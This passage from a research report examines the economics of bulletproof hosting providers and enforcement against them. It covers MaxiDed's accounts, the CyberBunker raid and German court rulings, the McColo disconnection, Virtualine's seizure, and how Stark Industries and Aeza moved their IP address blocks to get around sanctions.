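or just under 4% of the rent. A true expected value would use the mean number of days lost, but the researchers published only the median, which stands in for it here. If some customers lost their servers almost immediately, the mean would be higher. There is a limit to the error, though. Even if every server that ended early had failed on its first day, the loss would average only about $33 a lease.

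Customers limited their losses by renting for shorter periods when the risk was greater. Hosting companies shut down 19% of the spoofing servers, which were leased for about a month, and 16% of the servers on which abuse was not allowed, which were leased for about three months. The daily risk was more than three times as high for spoofing. Some customers abused the second group of servers anyway, which annoyed MaxiDed's staff, who thought these customers should have bought a more expensive package.

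Rent is only part of what a customer loses in a shutdown. If the risk stays at 19% a month, someone who rents a spoofing server for a year has a 92% chance of losing it at least once, but the expected loss of rent is only about $77 out of nearly $2,100. These terms are good for a customer who needs a server for a few days of attacks but poor for a criminal who runs a command-and-control server.

The table has no row for command-and-control servers. MaxiDed allowed them but kept them off its public list. One of the researchers learned this before the raid by posing as a customer in MaxiDed's live chat. The published figures therefore don't show how often hosting companies shut down command-and-control servers, which are the servers criminals most need to keep.

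### From WebMoney to cryptocurrency

A host can also lose its way of collecting payment. MaxiDed offered 23 payment methods over the years, three of which customers never used. WebMoney brought in $1.49 million and bitcoin $1.32 million, while the other methods together brought in less than $600,000. Bitcoin payments took off at the end of 2013. PayPal became difficult to use during 2015, and MaxiDed gave it up in early 2018, having added eight more cryptocurrencies around the end of 2017. By the time of the raid, bitcoin was about to overtake WebMoney. Noroozian and colleagues conclude that blocking WebMoney could have disrupted MaxiDed in its earlier years, but that cryptocurrency had since made such disruption much harder.

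Later leaks suggest that criminals now routinely pay for servers in cryptocurrency. Cloudflare's *Black Basta’s blunder* describes chats in which members of the ransomware gang Black Basta asked for cryptocurrency to pay for infrastructure, as members of the Conti gang had before them. DomainTools' *The APT35 Dump Episode 4* describes cryptocurrency receipts among the hosting records of an Iranian state hacking group. *FBI seizes ‘bulletproof’ hosting site accused of facilitating child abuse, money laundering* (Martin, 2026) reports that Virtualine put "NO-AML", a reference to anti-money-laundering checks, in the name of its bitcoin payment service. Investigators can still trace some of these payments.

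### Would higher costs drive such hosts out of business?

MaxiDed took in $3.4 million between 2011 and 2018 and paid $3.1 million of it to merchants and hosting companies. This left about $280,000 to pay for staff, offices and equipment. Noroozian and colleagues infer that even a small increase in operating costs might make such a business unsustainable. On these totals, a 9% rise in payments to merchants and hosting companies would have used up the $280,000.

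The yearly figures are harder to reconcile with this conclusion. MaxiDed's profit fell from $278,000 in 2013 to $7,000 in 2016. It then lost $306,000 in 2017 and another $185,000 in the first months of 2018. It was still trading when the police arrived, so its owners evidently had some reason other than current profit to keep it going.

The likely reason is DepFile, a file-sharing service and major hub for child sexual abuse material that MaxiDed's administrators also ran. DepFile rented its servers through MaxiDed and never paid its invoices, which came to about $399,000. That is roughly what MaxiDed earned from its 20% fee on merchants' sales over the whole period. If DepFile had paid, MaxiDed would have made about $680,000, or 18% of its revenue instead of 8%, and its payments to suppliers could have risen by 22% before it lost money. The losses in 2017 and 2018 were too large for the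 unpaid invoices to explain fully. DepFile itself made a profit of $4.4 million from 2013 to 2018. Noroozian and colleagues suggest that MaxiDed may have been worth more to its owners as a source of cheap, low-risk servers than as a business, in which case they could have absorbed much higher costs.

A host without a profitable sideline would be more exposed, unless it could raise its prices. Some customers would probably pay more. According to The Record's *US unseals indictment against alleged operators of Russian bulletproof hosting service*, prosecutors attribute losses of $62 million among 44 victims to criminals who used yalishanda's company, Media Land, and a sister company. That is about $1.4 million per victim, whereas doubling the price of MaxiDed's riskiest servers would add about $2,100 a year per server. A victim's loss is not the same as a criminal's income, but it is so much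 larger than the price increase that a ransomware gang would hardly notice paying more, though somebody who runs a file-sharing server for $67 a month might.

Customers could also switch to ordinary hosting companies. Flare's *Deciphering Black Basta’s Infrastructure from the Chat Leak* reports that Black Basta's leak site, administration panel and control servers ran mainly at legitimate companies such as Hetzner. The gang rented them through resellers that accepted cryptocurrency, and used bulletproof hosts for control servers that had to stay online despite complaints. This competition limits what a bulletproof host can charge. Noroozian and colleagues may therefore well be right that higher costs would drive some hosts out of business, but many of those hosts' customers could carry on from other servers.

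The researchers suggest that a credible threat of prosecution could raise hosts' costs. MaxiDed could advertise on the open web because its operators had little fear of arrest. A host that has to work in secret will have higher expenses and probably fewer customers. A similar threat may be why the veteran host ccweb took its service private in mid-2025, but Intel 471 could not confirm the reason.

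### Media Land and current prices

Media Land's records could eventually provide a second set of accounts to compare with MaxiDed's. In March 2025 somebody leaked a company database that shows who bought servers, who paid and in what currency, according to Risky Bulletin's *Hackers leak data from major bulletproof hosting provider*. Some files date from as late as February 2025. Nominis' *Crypto-Powered Cybercrime Ecosystem* adds that most payments were in cryptocurrency, which fits the trend at MaxiDed. Because the data came from an unknown hacker, researchers can't be as sure that it is unaltered as they could be with MaxiDed's servers, which went straight to the police.

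The security company Analyst1 has studied the database together with Black Basta's leaked chats. HEAL Security's *Inside the Leaks that Exposed the Hidden Infrastructure Behind a Ransomware Operation*, which summarises that work, gives no prices but reports that Black Basta, a single customer, had about 200 servers through Media Land. MaxiDed had 1,620 at its peak for all of its customers combined. Black Basta's servers used 17 to 20 gigabits per second of bandwidth, and the gang planned to increase this to 50. These numbers are a little surprising if the gang relied mainly on ordinary companies, as Flare reports. Perhaps it used Media Land to move large amounts of stolen data and kept its websites and control servers elsewhere.

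Media Land's technical contact told Black Basta that its servers were in a "private data center", not on rented networks. If that was true, MaxiDed's loss rates don't apply to them, because no unrelated hosting company could end the lease. The gang would have been less likely to lose a single server but more likely to lose all 200 at once. Media Land's other infrastructure, which the US Department of Justice says was in China, Finland, the Netherlands and the United States, was less well protected.

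MaxiDed may not have been typical even of hosts that used other companies' servers. When police closed it, it was offering 2,921 packages that allowed abuse, while the largest of five resellers in an earlier study offered 55. The market has also changed since 2018. Trend Micro reports that traditional bulletproof hosting is fading and more tailored services are replacing it. No single provider seems to dominate. Kapko reports that Virtualine, one of the most active in 2026, received just under a fifth of the criminal money that researchers tracked.

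Recent prices are hard to compare with MaxiDed's because the services differ. A seller called reming charges $80 for one domain name on a fast-flux service and rents out VPSs separately. *Self-replicating seedbox servers using programmable money* puts the cost of a VPS with 400 gigabytes of storage at €98 for 30 days. That is €245 a month per terabyte, compared with €20 to €25 for ordinary cloud storage. The researchers expect only people whose content is at risk of a takedown to pay so much. But most of the difference comes from renting small servers at retail prices, so it is a poor measure of what a host charges for tolerating abuse.

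Reming had allegedly been a reseller for yalishanda and appears to have started the new service after yalishanda's failed. Its adverts promised better uptime for the same price as earlier services. If the adverts were accurate, the loss of a leading host did not make fast flux more expensive, perhaps because several sellers were competing for its customers.

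## What happens when police seize a provider?

A bulletproof host or its customer can usually replace a lost server within days, so police sometimes try to seize a host's machines and records and arrest its staff at the same time. One of the largest attempts came in September 2019, when more than 600 officers raided CyberBunker, a host in a former NATO bunker in western Germany. The raid closed the business, and a court later convicted eight people. But prosecutors could identify few customers, and the court acquitted the operators of aiding the customers' crimes.

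### The first bunker

CyberBunker began in the Netherlands, where the Dutchman Herman-Johan Xennt bought a former NATO bunker in Goes in 1995, according to DatacenterDynamics. From about 2000, he and his partners hosted other people's websites and promised anonymity and absolute protection from any state interference, according to a judgment of Germany's Federal Court of Justice, BGH (2023). In 2002 a fire broke out in the bunker, and the emergency services discovered an ecstasy laboratory. Krebs on Security (2019) reports that prosecutors charged nobody over the laboratory, that another tenant was blamed, and that the authorities refused Xennt's group a business licence in 2003.

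The group lost its bunker because of the refusal, but it kept its customers. Guido Blaauw, whose company bought the Dutch bunker in 2011, told Krebs on Security that the servers were in Amsterdam after the fire, while the group went on advertising an ultra-secure bunker for 11 years. In June 2013 a Dutch foundation that Xennt chaired bought a second bunker from the German government, on a 13-hectare site in Traben-Trarbach, a small wine town on the Mosel. It had five underground floors and over 300 rooms. The group gradually moved its servers there but left the impression on its website that they were still in the Netherlands.

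The town's mayor, who had once worked in the bunker as a programmer, asked to see what the new owner was doing. He visited twice and could look behind every door he wanted, as DW's *Dark web Cyberbunker trial breaks new ground* (2020) reports. He learned only after the raid what the servers might have been used for.

### "No matter what"

CyberBunker promised every customer a "stay online policy, no matter what!" It accepted any content except child sexual abuse images and terrorism. Customers could order from any email address without giving a name, and they paid more than 90% of the rent in bitcoin. CyberBunker registered most of its IP addresses to a Dutch shell company, so police who looked up an address got that company's name.

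Complaints arrived constantly, and the group had set up special email addresses for them to look respectable. According to the BGH, staff left about 80% of the messages unread and ignored most of the others. When they did answer, they used false names and said the abuse would stop. They then wrote to the customer, formally asked for an end to the abuse, and added that they would try to keep the customer online whatever was on the server. They also offered a new IP address or a paid "stealth service" to hide the old one. After the police asked about a drug market, Xennt destroyed the hard disk in question. When another request arrived, a young technician falsely told the police that the data was gone because the customer had stopped paying.

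The group worried more about its upstream providers than about the police. It switched off a server in a few cases of repeated complaints because it feared that an upstream provider might block more of its addresses or disconnect the whole bunker. This caution may explain why, as Kopp and colleagues found in archived routing data, the bunker's three blocks of addresses reached the internet through the same upstream providers from June 2013 until the raid. A routing-based detector such as ASwatch would therefore have missed one of Europe's best-known bulletproof hosts.

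### Five years of investigation

Xennt's history had caught the attention of Jörg Angerer, a senior German prosecutor, but more than a year passed before a formal investigation began. In 2015 a cybercrime unit tapped a cable that led into the bunker, and investigators found illegal pages involved in drugs and fraud in the unencrypted traffic. They also bought thousands of dollars' worth of bitcoin, built a website that looked like a fraudulent lottery, and tried to have CyberBunker host it. According to DatacenterDynamics, they wanted to prove that the company actively helped customers it knew to be criminals.

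The police chose an evening when everyone from the bunker was out at a dinner celebrating an employee's inheritance. They seized 403 servers, 412 hard drives, 57 phones and about €100,000 in cash. The timing probably mattered because Xennt had already destroyed one disk after a written request and would have had a strong motive to destroy others during a siege.

The raid took all the servers in the bunker offline at once, so it achieved the first aim of enforcement for CyberBunker's own machines. It is less clear how much crime it stopped. Wall Street Market, which had been the second largest online drug market of its kind in the world, had already closed that spring. The operators of another customer, the forum Fraudsters, changed hosts regularly, sometimes daily, and had last used the bunker in March 2017, so the raid would hardly have affected them.

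### Guilty of running it, acquitted of aiding

The trial opened in Trier in October 2020. It was one of Germany's largest cybercrime trials and the first to focus on people who host illegal markets, according to DW's *German court jails operators of darknet cyber hub* (2021). On 13 December 2021 the court convicted all eight defendants of membership in a criminal organisation. It sentenced Xennt to five years and nine months. Six others, including two of his sons and his partner, received sentences ranging from two years and four months to four years and three months. The young technician received a one-year suspended sentence.

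The prosecutors had also charged the defendants with aiding about 249,000 crimes committed by customers or by people who traded on the customers' sites. The court counted 243,786 crimes on three platforms, 239,617 of them drug sales on Wall Street Market, but acquitted every defendant of aiding them. The market's operators had paid up to €3,735 a month in rent, less than 4% of the €100,000 to €150,000 a month they earned in commission in 2019.

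Both sides appealed. In September 2023 the BGH upheld the prison sentences and the acquittals, but made the convictions slightly more severe in name by adding that the organisation was aimed at particularly serious crimes. The prosecutors won on one point, confiscation. The trial court had confiscated the bunker site but refused to confiscate much of the computer equipment, partly because nobody could link each item to a particular crime. The BGH held that all of the data centre's equipment had served the criminal organisation, and sent the question of confiscating it back for a new hearing.

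### What a host has to know

Under German law, a person is guilty of aiding a crime only if they intend to help and have some idea of the crime. They need not know the details, but they must recognise its essential features, especially what kind of wrong it is and what it attacks, or at least consider these possible and accept them. In *Doppelter Gehilfenvorsatz bei Bereitstellen von IT-Infrastruktur für Betreiber illegaler Handelsplattformen im Internet*, a commentary on the judgment, law professor Safferling (2023) stresses that a willingness to assist any crime whatever is not enough.

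CyberBunker's staff knew that most of their customers were criminals, but when they set up a particular server, they didn't know whether the customer would sell drugs, steal card numbers or do nothing illegal. In several cases they found out only after the charged crimes had ended, and later knowledge does not make earlier help a crime. Xennt learned on 26 August 2014 that one customer ran a drug market called Cannabis Road, two days after the last sale in the indictment. He and five others learned about Wall Street Market after the police seized a server on 2 May 2019, the day the charged sales ended.

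This rule seems to reward a host for leaving its complaints unread. The BGH mentions that some German scholars would accept vaguer knowledge in such cases, but it declined to lower the standard for cybercrime and said that decision belongs to the legislature.

The charge of belonging to a criminal organisation avoided most of the difficulty, because a member need not have committed any of the crimes that the organisation exists to commit. The BGH counted continuing to host a drug market after a complaint or a police request had revealed it as one of those crimes, but not renting out a server without knowing about its illegal use. CyberBunker had promised its customers that it would keep hosting them in such cases. The court could therefore convict even the bookkeeper, who knew how the business worked and accepted that it might be helping drug dealers, although nobody showed that she had learned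 of any particular crime.

This charge doesn't fit every bulletproof host. The law requires more than two people, some organisation, and a common interest beyond each member's wish to earn money. CyberBunker met the last condition partly because its members believed in an internet free of state control and Xennt used the income to develop encrypted phones. A reseller who works alone can't be a criminal organisation. A larger group that cares only about profit could argue that it has no such interest, though the BGH accepts an elaborate structure as evidence of one.

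In the CyberBunker case, the court gave less weight to the share of criminal customers than to what the operators did once they knew about a crime. Steven Murdoch, a security engineer at University College London, told DW as the trial began that any large organisation will have "terrible people" among its customers, so the question is what proportion they make up. The trial court put CyberBunker's proportion at 83.86%. The BGH rejected the figure because the court had counted servers, although some customers rented several and some servers held several customers, and because the count covered only a single day. Even without the figure, the evidence showed that most of the rented space served crime, and the convictions stood.

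The BGH also held that the defendants could not rely on the EU rule that protects hosting companies from liability for content they don't know about. It reasoned that the rule covers neutral, passive storage, whereas CyberBunker's service included hiding customers from the police, and that the rule doesn't protect a host that knows about a crime and continues its service. Since 2024 the protection has been part of the Digital Services Act, which keeps the knowledge condition. Neither reason depends on whether a host checks its customers' identities, so a KYC-free cloud that responds to complaints is probably still protected.

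### A new offence that leaves out the host

After the raid, Germany made it a crime to run an internet trading platform for criminal purposes, under section 127 of the criminal code, in force since 1 October 2021. The government wanted to help prosecutors pursue operators who don't know which illegal goods are being sold on their platforms. The law could not apply to CyberBunker's operators, who had acted before it existed.

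Section 127 might not have helped prosecutors much even if it had applied. The Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Strafgesetzbuches* (2021), the government's draft, included providing server infrastructure in the section's heading. The Bundestag's *Gesetz zur Änderung des Strafgesetzbuches* (2021), the version that parliament passed, mentions only running the platform in that heading. Prosecutors would therefore normally have to treat a host as aiding the operator. This would be easier than before because they would no longer need to connect the host with individual drug sales. But they would still have to show that the host at least suspected a particular customer of running such a platform, and CyberBunker's staff had no such suspicion about the platforms in the indictment.

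Zöller (2021), in *Die Strafbarkeit des Betreibens krimineller Handelsplattformen im Internet*, argued that existing law left no gap for the new offence to fill. The CyberBunker case partly supports this, because the older offence was enough to imprison the operators. The acquittals are harder to reconcile with his argument, since a lone host who never reads complaints could still escape both charges.

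### What the bunker's traffic looked like

Court records describe the customers that investigators found. To get a broader picture from the outside, Kopp and colleagues searched weekly records of about 200 million domain names from 2016 to 2019 and found 1,159 that had pointed to the bunker. These names used 207 of the bunker's roughly 2,300 IP addresses, and 18 addresses held nearly 70% of the names.

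The researchers found archived home pages for 468 of the names and sorted them by hand. Only 33 were about drugs, and 37 were shops of other kinds, some of them selling fake goods. The largest group, 152, were blogs, many with automatically generated text meant to attract visitors. Another 112 were parked, meaning someone owned the name but had put no real site there. These sites look less criminal than those in the court's account because the big drug markets had dark web addresses, which don't appear in ordinary domain records.

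The researchers also obtained samples of the bunker's traffic from a large internet provider and an internet exchange, where networks pass traffic to one another. These recorded 18.9 terabytes over six weeks in June and July 2019, or roughly 42 megabits per second, although the paper gives a lower average. Black Basta's servers at Media Land later used more than 400 times as much bandwidth. The two observation points did not capture all the bunker's traffic, but a host can evidently support a huge number of crimes with very little bandwidth.

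Two patterns in the traffic suggested attacks. Somebody in the bunker was scanning more than 22 million addresses for routers with a particular security hole. The web traffic leaving the bunker also contained unusually many packets of 200 to 300 bytes. Ordinary web traffic consists mostly of very small packets and nearly full ones, which the researchers confirmed at two other hosting companies. The unusual packets went to about 400 address blocks and may have been instructions to hacked computers, but the samples did not include their contents. The data ends two months before the raid, so it can't show how much of this activity resumed elsewhere.

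### 227 cases and few names

The seized servers gave prosecutors plenty of evidence of crimes. By December 2021 they had opened 227 follow-up cases against CyberBunker's customers, according to a report in the Austrian newspaper Der Standard quoted in *Darknet operators of “cyber bunker” convicted and sentenced in Germany* (Dissent, 2021). Angerer said they had to drop most of these cases because they had no leads to the customers' identities. Some investigations were still under way.

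This is to be expected from how CyberBunker took orders. Police may find a complete drug shop on a seized disk, but only an email address and a bitcoin payment in the rental record. They can trace some bitcoin payments, and customers sometimes leave personal details on a server by mistake, so a few cases may have succeeded. But seizing the host could not give police information it had never collected. The MaxiDed takedown of 2018 had at least given investigators a database of orders and payments.

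CyberBunker's operators found it harder to return than in 2003. They lost the bunker and their hardware, and several went to prison. But the longest sentence ended by mid-2025 if the court counted the time since the raid toward it.

### McColo and the fall in spam

When McColo lost its upstream providers in November 2008, spam fell worldwide within a day. McColo's customers had used its servers to control several of the largest botnets, which are networks of hacked home and office computers. These computers sent the spam, and they had lost contact with the control servers. Spam fell by roughly two thirds, though estimates at the time ranged from about half to three quarters.

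The fall in spam lasted about four months. A few days after the disconnection, McColo found another upstream provider and came back online for some hours, long enough for one botnet's operators to direct many of their hacked computers to new servers in Russia. Other groups rebuilt their botnets or started new ones, and by the second half of March 2009 there was about as much spam as before.

The disconnection compares well with the CyberBunker raid as a way of stopping crime. It did not need five years of investigation or hundreds of officers, and nobody has measured a comparable effect from the raid. It did badly on the other two aims. The upstream companies took no disks or records, so the police gained no evidence about customers, and the people behind the botnets were free to start again.

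The same method might have worked at Traben-Trarbach, where the group feared its upstream providers enough to drop customers. But it would have ended the wiretap and warned Xennt of the investigation. Police who want convictions may have to leave a host online for years while they collect evidence, and its customers keep committing crimes. Nearly all the drug sales the Trier court counted took place after investigators tapped the cable.

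### Virtualine's offer to move

In October 2026, the FBI led the seizure of Virtualine's main domain, with help from Germany, the Netherlands and Britain. The seizure took much less from the host than either earlier case did. Martin reports that the US authorities neither named the operators nor announced any charges.

In March 2026, Virtualine advertised an "additional protection plan" for customers named in official requests it received. According to the US Department of Justice, it offered to move such a customer's servers to "another shell company not affiliated with Virtualine" and then switch them back on. Under this plan, if police asked Virtualine to identify a customer, it would have warned the customer to move instead. A later request to Virtualine might have produced nothing, because the servers would have belonged to another company on paper.

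The advertisement doesn't prove that Virtualine could carry out such moves, or that it survived the seizure. On 3 November, a week after the announcement, Wes (2026), in *[GAME THEORY] The Criminal Host Sold a Recovery Plan*, an analysis for the security newsletter AlphaHunt, found no evidence that Virtualine had restored a customer's service. That is weak evidence of a shutdown, because a server that never went offline wouldn't need restoring. The illegal site that Virtualine had helped a customer build was still online on the day of the announcement, but it is unknown whether the rest of the service stayed up.

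Wes also warns against counting every site that reappears as a success for the host. A customer with backups and money can rent a server elsewhere without Virtualine's help, so investigators would need evidence linking Virtualine to the move to show that it had recovered. This affects what the police should do next, because arresting Virtualine's operators would do little about customers who had already rebuilt their sites without them.

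On present evidence, the seizure made Virtualine harder to find but did not clearly stop any crime, and no customer has been publicly identified as a result. Payment records may eventually help identify customers, since seizing a domain doesn't erase them. Kapko reports that TRM Labs has traced payments to Virtualine from ransomware groups including Qilin, INC and DragonForce, but the police would still have to find the people who made the payments. Virtualine's operators can also trade under other names, including Secury, Lanedo and Omegatech.

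### Recent server seizures

In February 2025, Dutch police seized 127 servers from Zservers, a Russia-linked host, in the same week that the United States, Britain and Australia sanctioned it for allegedly supporting the ransomware gang LockBit. In May 2026, they seized another 800 servers in a case connected with Stark Industries, and the Limburg seizure followed that October.

Seizing a server stops whatever was running on it, unless the customer has a copy elsewhere. Keeping the customer offline is harder because the market has so many sellers. Intel 471, as summarised by Martin, found that recent disruptions have driven customers to newer hosts run by former resellers. Demand has remained, and police now face a larger number of smaller targets.

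The Limburg seizure may do more to identify customers. Police have information on more than 3,000 of them but have not said what it includes. If the host asked customers for as little information as CyberBunker did, many of the resulting investigations will probably end for the same reason Angerer's did.

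## Do sanctions cut a provider off?

Western police can raid a bunker in Germany or a data centre in the Netherlands, but not an office in St Petersburg. When a host's owners live in a country that won't arrest them for serving foreign criminals, other governments can sanction the owners and their companies. Sanctions ban people and companies in the sanctioning country from dealing with the host. They don't switch off its servers, but governments hope the host will lose its internet connection, IP addresses and bank. Researchers tracked three of the hosts sanctioned in 2025, and none went offline as a direct result. The best documented, Stark Industries, was seriously disrupted only a year later, when Dutch investigators seized more than 800 servers and arrested two men suspected of helping it evade the sanctions.

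### What a listing forbids

When the United States sanctions a host, it freezes whatever the host owns in the country or keeps with an American company. *Treasury Sanctions Global Bulletproof Hosting Service Enabling Cybercriminals and Technology Theft*, the U.S. Treasury's announcement about the Russian host Aeza, explains that Americans also may not supply a listed host with money, goods or services, or accept any from it. This rules out American upstream providers, address lessors, banks and cryptocurrency exchanges. The ban generally covers transactions that only pass through the United States as well. The freeze extends to any company at least half owned by listed persons, even if the company itself isn't listed. The Treasury can fine a company that did not know it was dealing with a listed host, and it can penalise foreign companies too.

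European Union sanctions similarly bind companies in the member states. In the Netherlands, it is a crime to make economic resources available, directly or indirectly, to a company on the EU sanctions list.

The effect of sanctions on a host's IP addresses is less obvious. RIPE NCC, the registry for Europe, is Dutch and has to freeze the addresses of anyone on the sanctions list. CENTR, an association of European domain registries, reported in 2021 that RIPE NCC did not consider addresses economic resources and wanted an exemption, but that the foreign ministry saw no legal basis for one. A freeze can stop a listed company from transferring its addresses, but it achieves little if the company has already done so.

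### Stark Industries and the leaked list

Two Moldovan brothers, Ivan and Iurie Neculiti, registered Stark Industries Solutions in Britain on 10 February 2022, two weeks before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Stark was mainly a brand under which resellers could sell servers belonging to the brothers' main company, PQ.Hosting. The pro-Russian group NoName057(16) soon used Stark to attack websites by flooding them with traffic. On 20 May 2025 the EU sanctioned Stark and both brothers for enabling Russian state-backed cyberattacks and disinformation. Some news reports say the EU also sanctioned PQ.Hosting, but according to Recorded Future's *One Step Ahead* (2025), the fullest account of the case, the EU only mentioned that company in its reasons for the sanctions.

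By then Stark no longer owned the network on paper. On 8 May the Moldovan service of Radio Free Europe had reported, based on a leaked EU document, that the EU was about to sanction the brothers. Five days later a new Moldovan company, PQ Hosting Plus, appeared in the RIPE registry. By 16 May, four days before the listing, it held Stark's ASN.

Some of the preparations came before the leak. A Moscow company called UFO Hosting, founded in February, had taken over many of Stark's Russian addresses by mid-April. Recorded Future, a company that tracks cyber threats, believes the brothers probably saw the sanctions coming. They may also have had other reasons to separate their Russian business, so keeping the list secret might have slowed the move without preventing it.

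Stark's address blocks were transferred again after the listing. On 28 May a Dutch company, WorkTitans BV, received an entry in the registry. It presented itself as a recruitment firm, and the vacancy search on its website was broken. The next day PQ.Hosting announced that it had ceased to exist and had handed everything to a new business, THE.Hosting, whose terms of service named WorkTitans as the company behind it. The blocks began moving to WorkTitans the same day, and in June WorkTitans obtained its own ASN.

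Recorded Future connects the three successor companies, PQ Hosting Plus, UFO Hosting and WorkTitans, through an email address that appears in the registry accounts controlling their entries. The address belongs to a Russian network operator linked to a business that sells help with registry paperwork. The shared address is good evidence that the transfers were coordinated but weaker evidence of common ownership, since unrelated companies could hire the same person.

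### What moved and what stayed behind

A registry entry shows who holds an address block but not whether anyone is using it. GreyNoise's *Stark Industries Shell Game* measures activity separately, using sensors that record scanning and attacks across the internet. Stark's old network, now registered to PQ Hosting Plus, remained active through the summer of 2025. Activity on the WorkTitans network began to rise in the week of 25 August. Activity on the old network fell sharply in the week of 20 October and had almost stopped by 10 November. The kinds of scanning and attack were nearly identical on both networks, so GreyNoise concluded that the same operation had moved.

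Some customers did not move with the host. Of the 35 commercial VPN services GreyNoise had seen on the old network, 11 did not appear on the new one, although nine services not seen on the old network did. The new network also used fewer addresses. GreyNoise takes this as a sign of greater efficiency, but it could equally mean that the host had lost business. The comparison is uncertain because an unusual burst of activity inflated the address count in August and September.

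In August 2025, before most of the traffic had moved, Recorded Future judged the sanctions "largely ineffective", with no significant or lasting disruption. Later measurements broadly support that judgment. GreyNoise always saw traffic from at least one of the two networks.

The host also stayed connected to the rest of the internet. In September, KrebsOnSecurity's *Bulletproof Host Stark Industries Evades EU Sanctions* (2025) pointed out that the EU had overlooked MIRhosting, a Dutch company that had been one of Stark's two main connections. MIRhosting's operator, Andrey Nesterenko, had previously copied Youssef Zinad into emails with KrebsOnSecurity and described him as part of MIRhosting's legal team. Company records linked Zinad to WorkTitans.

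WorkTitans depended entirely on MIRhosting for its internet connection, according to KrebsOnSecurity (2026). WorkTitans' registry entry listed ten networks it would exchange traffic with, including some of the world's largest carriers. But such an entry only records what the operator is willing to do, and many of those connections may never have existed.

### The Dutch arrests

The Dutch financial investigation service FIOD arrested Nesterenko and Zinad on 18 May 2026, almost exactly a year after the EU listing. SecurityWeek takes this date from FIOD's announcement, and NL Times' *Two arrested for facilitating pro-Russia cyberattacks, violating EU sanctions* (2026) also places the arrests on that Monday. FIOD announced them on Friday 22 May, although a summary by the law firm Willkie, *Dutch authorities arrest two men suspected of violating Russia sanctions* (2026), dates the announcement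 to 18 May. Investigators searched three business premises and two data centres and took the servers, laptops, phones and company records.

FIOD suspects both men of making economic resources available to sanctioned parties. The Record's *Dutch authorities arrest men suspected of providing infrastructure for Russian cyber operations* (2026) reports that investigators allege Zinad ran and indirectly owned a company set up to get around the sanctions, and that Nesterenko's company connected its servers to the internet. FIOD described the first company, WorkTitans, as newly established. The Dutch company register dates it to 2019, so only its hosting business was new.

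Nesterenko denies wrongdoing. He told the newspaper de Volkskrant that he had ended all services to the Neculiti brothers when the sanctions took effect, and told KrebsOnSecurity that the change to THE.Hosting was not meant to evade them. He said that WorkTitans had received the hardware and customers before the sanctions. The registry shows that the addresses moved nine days after the listing, but it doesn't record who owned the machines or held the customers' contracts, so it can't confirm or disprove his account. Even an earlier sale might not clear him if the brothers still controlled or profited from the business. Zinad has not responded to requests for comment.

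The two sides also disagree about attacks on Danish government bodies during the municipal elections of November 2025. De Volkskrant reviewed data in which pro-Russian attackers used the networks of WorkTitans and MIRhosting more than any others that week. MIRhosting replied that it had seen no unusual peaks in its traffic and had received no complaints before the newspaper's report. It said it supplied WorkTitans only with space, power and a connection, and had no access to the data on the servers. The lack of a peak is weak evidence that attackers didn't use its network, because a server can direct an attack while other computers send the traffic. But de Volkskrant's data doesn't show that MIRhosting knew about the attacks.

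MIRhosting suspended its services to WorkTitans while it investigated. When The Next Web last updated *Dutch police seized 800 servers used by Russian hackers to attack Europe*, FIOD's investigation was still open and nobody outside MIRhosting had verified the traffic data the company had published in its defence.

After the seizure, THE.Hosting told customers that the data on the seized servers was lost and could not be recovered. A year of sanctions had not caused such a loss, but FIOD could act because of the sanctions. The EU listing had made it a crime to serve Stark, so investigators did not have to prove that the two men knew about any particular attack, which the prosecutors in the CyberBunker case had failed to prove.

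### Aeza's new companies

Russia sometimes arrests the owners of such hosts. In April 2025 it arrested two founders of Aeza, a host in St Petersburg, over their alleged part in running BlackSprut, a Russian drug market. Aeza responded that a new general director would be the only significant change, according to Qurium's *Disinformation, Malware and Drugs*.

On 1 July the US Treasury, working with Britain's National Crime Agency, sanctioned Aeza, three affiliated companies and four of its leaders. It accused Aeza of hosting BlackSprut, the BianLian ransomware group and several programs that steal passwords. Within hours, a Serbian company called Smart Digital Ideas appeared in the RIPE registry and began receiving Aeza's American IP addresses. The Serbian company's ASN was registered on 7 July, with Aeza International, one of the sanctioned companies, as its sponsor. Aeza was not on the EU's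 sanctions list, so RIPE NCC had no European sanctions to enforce against it.

Hypercore, a British company, was Aeza's other new outlet. Silent Push found that Hypercore received an ASN on 10 July and that address ranges began moving to it from Aeza's network on 20 July. Hypercore's network soon held more than 2,100 addresses, unusually fast growth for a new network.

Aeza did not have to move everything. In November 2025, Recorded Future (2025) found that about half of Aeza International's address blocks still reached the internet through the German company aurologic. Aurologic's chief executive, Joseph Hofmann, had argued on a web forum that the sanctioned Aeza Group LLC was not his customer. The routing data were consistent with that, but the Treasury had also sanctioned Aeza International, whose traffic aurologic carried. Recorded Future thinks aurologic may not have been breaking German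 law. Hofmann had told journalists in 2024 that he waited for the authorities to contact him, because if he threw out every suspicious customer he would eventually have no sales.

According to the same report, Aeza hosted 7.5% of the main control servers for DDoSia, the software NoName057(16) uses in its attacks. The count covers July 2024 to July 2025, almost entirely before the Treasury acted, so it shows how important Aeza was to the attackers but not how well it withstood the sanctions.

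The United States and Britain then sanctioned the replacements. Both listed Hypercore on 19 November 2025, and the Treasury added two more companies, Smart Digital Ideas and one in Uzbekistan, and two more people. One of the two people had allegedly created new companies and payment methods for Aeza, according to Willkie's *United States joins Australia and the United Kingdom to sanction Media Land* (2025). Routing data from the network company Hurricane Electric shows that Hypercore's network disappeared from the internet on 27 February 2026, 100 days after the listing. The sanctions may have made Hypercore useless to Aeza. But Aeza can change companies in hours, so it could also have abandoned the name because it had become known, and the addresses may be in use on another network.

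Vejnbender (2025) reported for the Czech investigative outlet investigace.cz that the EU had still not sanctioned Aeza in December 2025, even though the host had operated servers in Europe.

### Zservers and Media Land

The evidence on two other Russian hosts is thinner. On 11 February 2025 the United States, Britain and Australia jointly sanctioned Zservers over its alleged support for LockBit. Baker McKenzie's *US, Australia and UK impose first coordinated sanctions under Trump Administration* describes this as the first such joint action under that administration. Britain also sanctioned a front company and six employees, according to Willkie (2025). The governments did not publish measurements of Zservers' network afterwards, and the Dutch police seizure that same week would make such measurements hard to interpret.

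The three governments sanctioned Media Land and yalishanda, its general director, on 19 November 2025. The Record's *US, allies sanction Russian bulletproof hosting services for ransomware support* lists LockBit, BlackSuit and Play among the gangs Media Land had allegedly served. A British official predicted in the National Crime Agency's *Prolific bulletproof hosting service sanctioned by the UK and allies* that the sanctions would "inhibit" criminals' ability to plan, launch and profit from their schemes.

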